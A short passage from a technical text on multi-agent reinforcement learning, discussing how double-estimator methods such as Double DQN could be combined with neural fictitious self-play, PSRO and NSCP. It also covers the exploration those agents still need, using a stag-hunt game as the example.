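Neural fictitious self-play and PSRO both find best responses with a separate learner, so a designer could use Double DQN's target in neural fictitious self-play, or train PSRO's responses with Double Q-learning, without changing the rest of either method. NSCP could keep two tables of joint-action values, using one to choose its next action and the other to estimate that action's value, with the same opponent model for both.

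Agents would still need to explore with any of these changes. Exploration phases use random actions, the two-timescale method uses Boltzmann choices, and shared-experience PSRO tries out unfinished responses. Even NSCP has to hunt stag with its partner at least once to learn that doing so gives a reward of 4. An exploration bonus or deliberate optimism like M-Qubed's could direct some of these trials towards neglected actions, and either could work alongside a double estimator.
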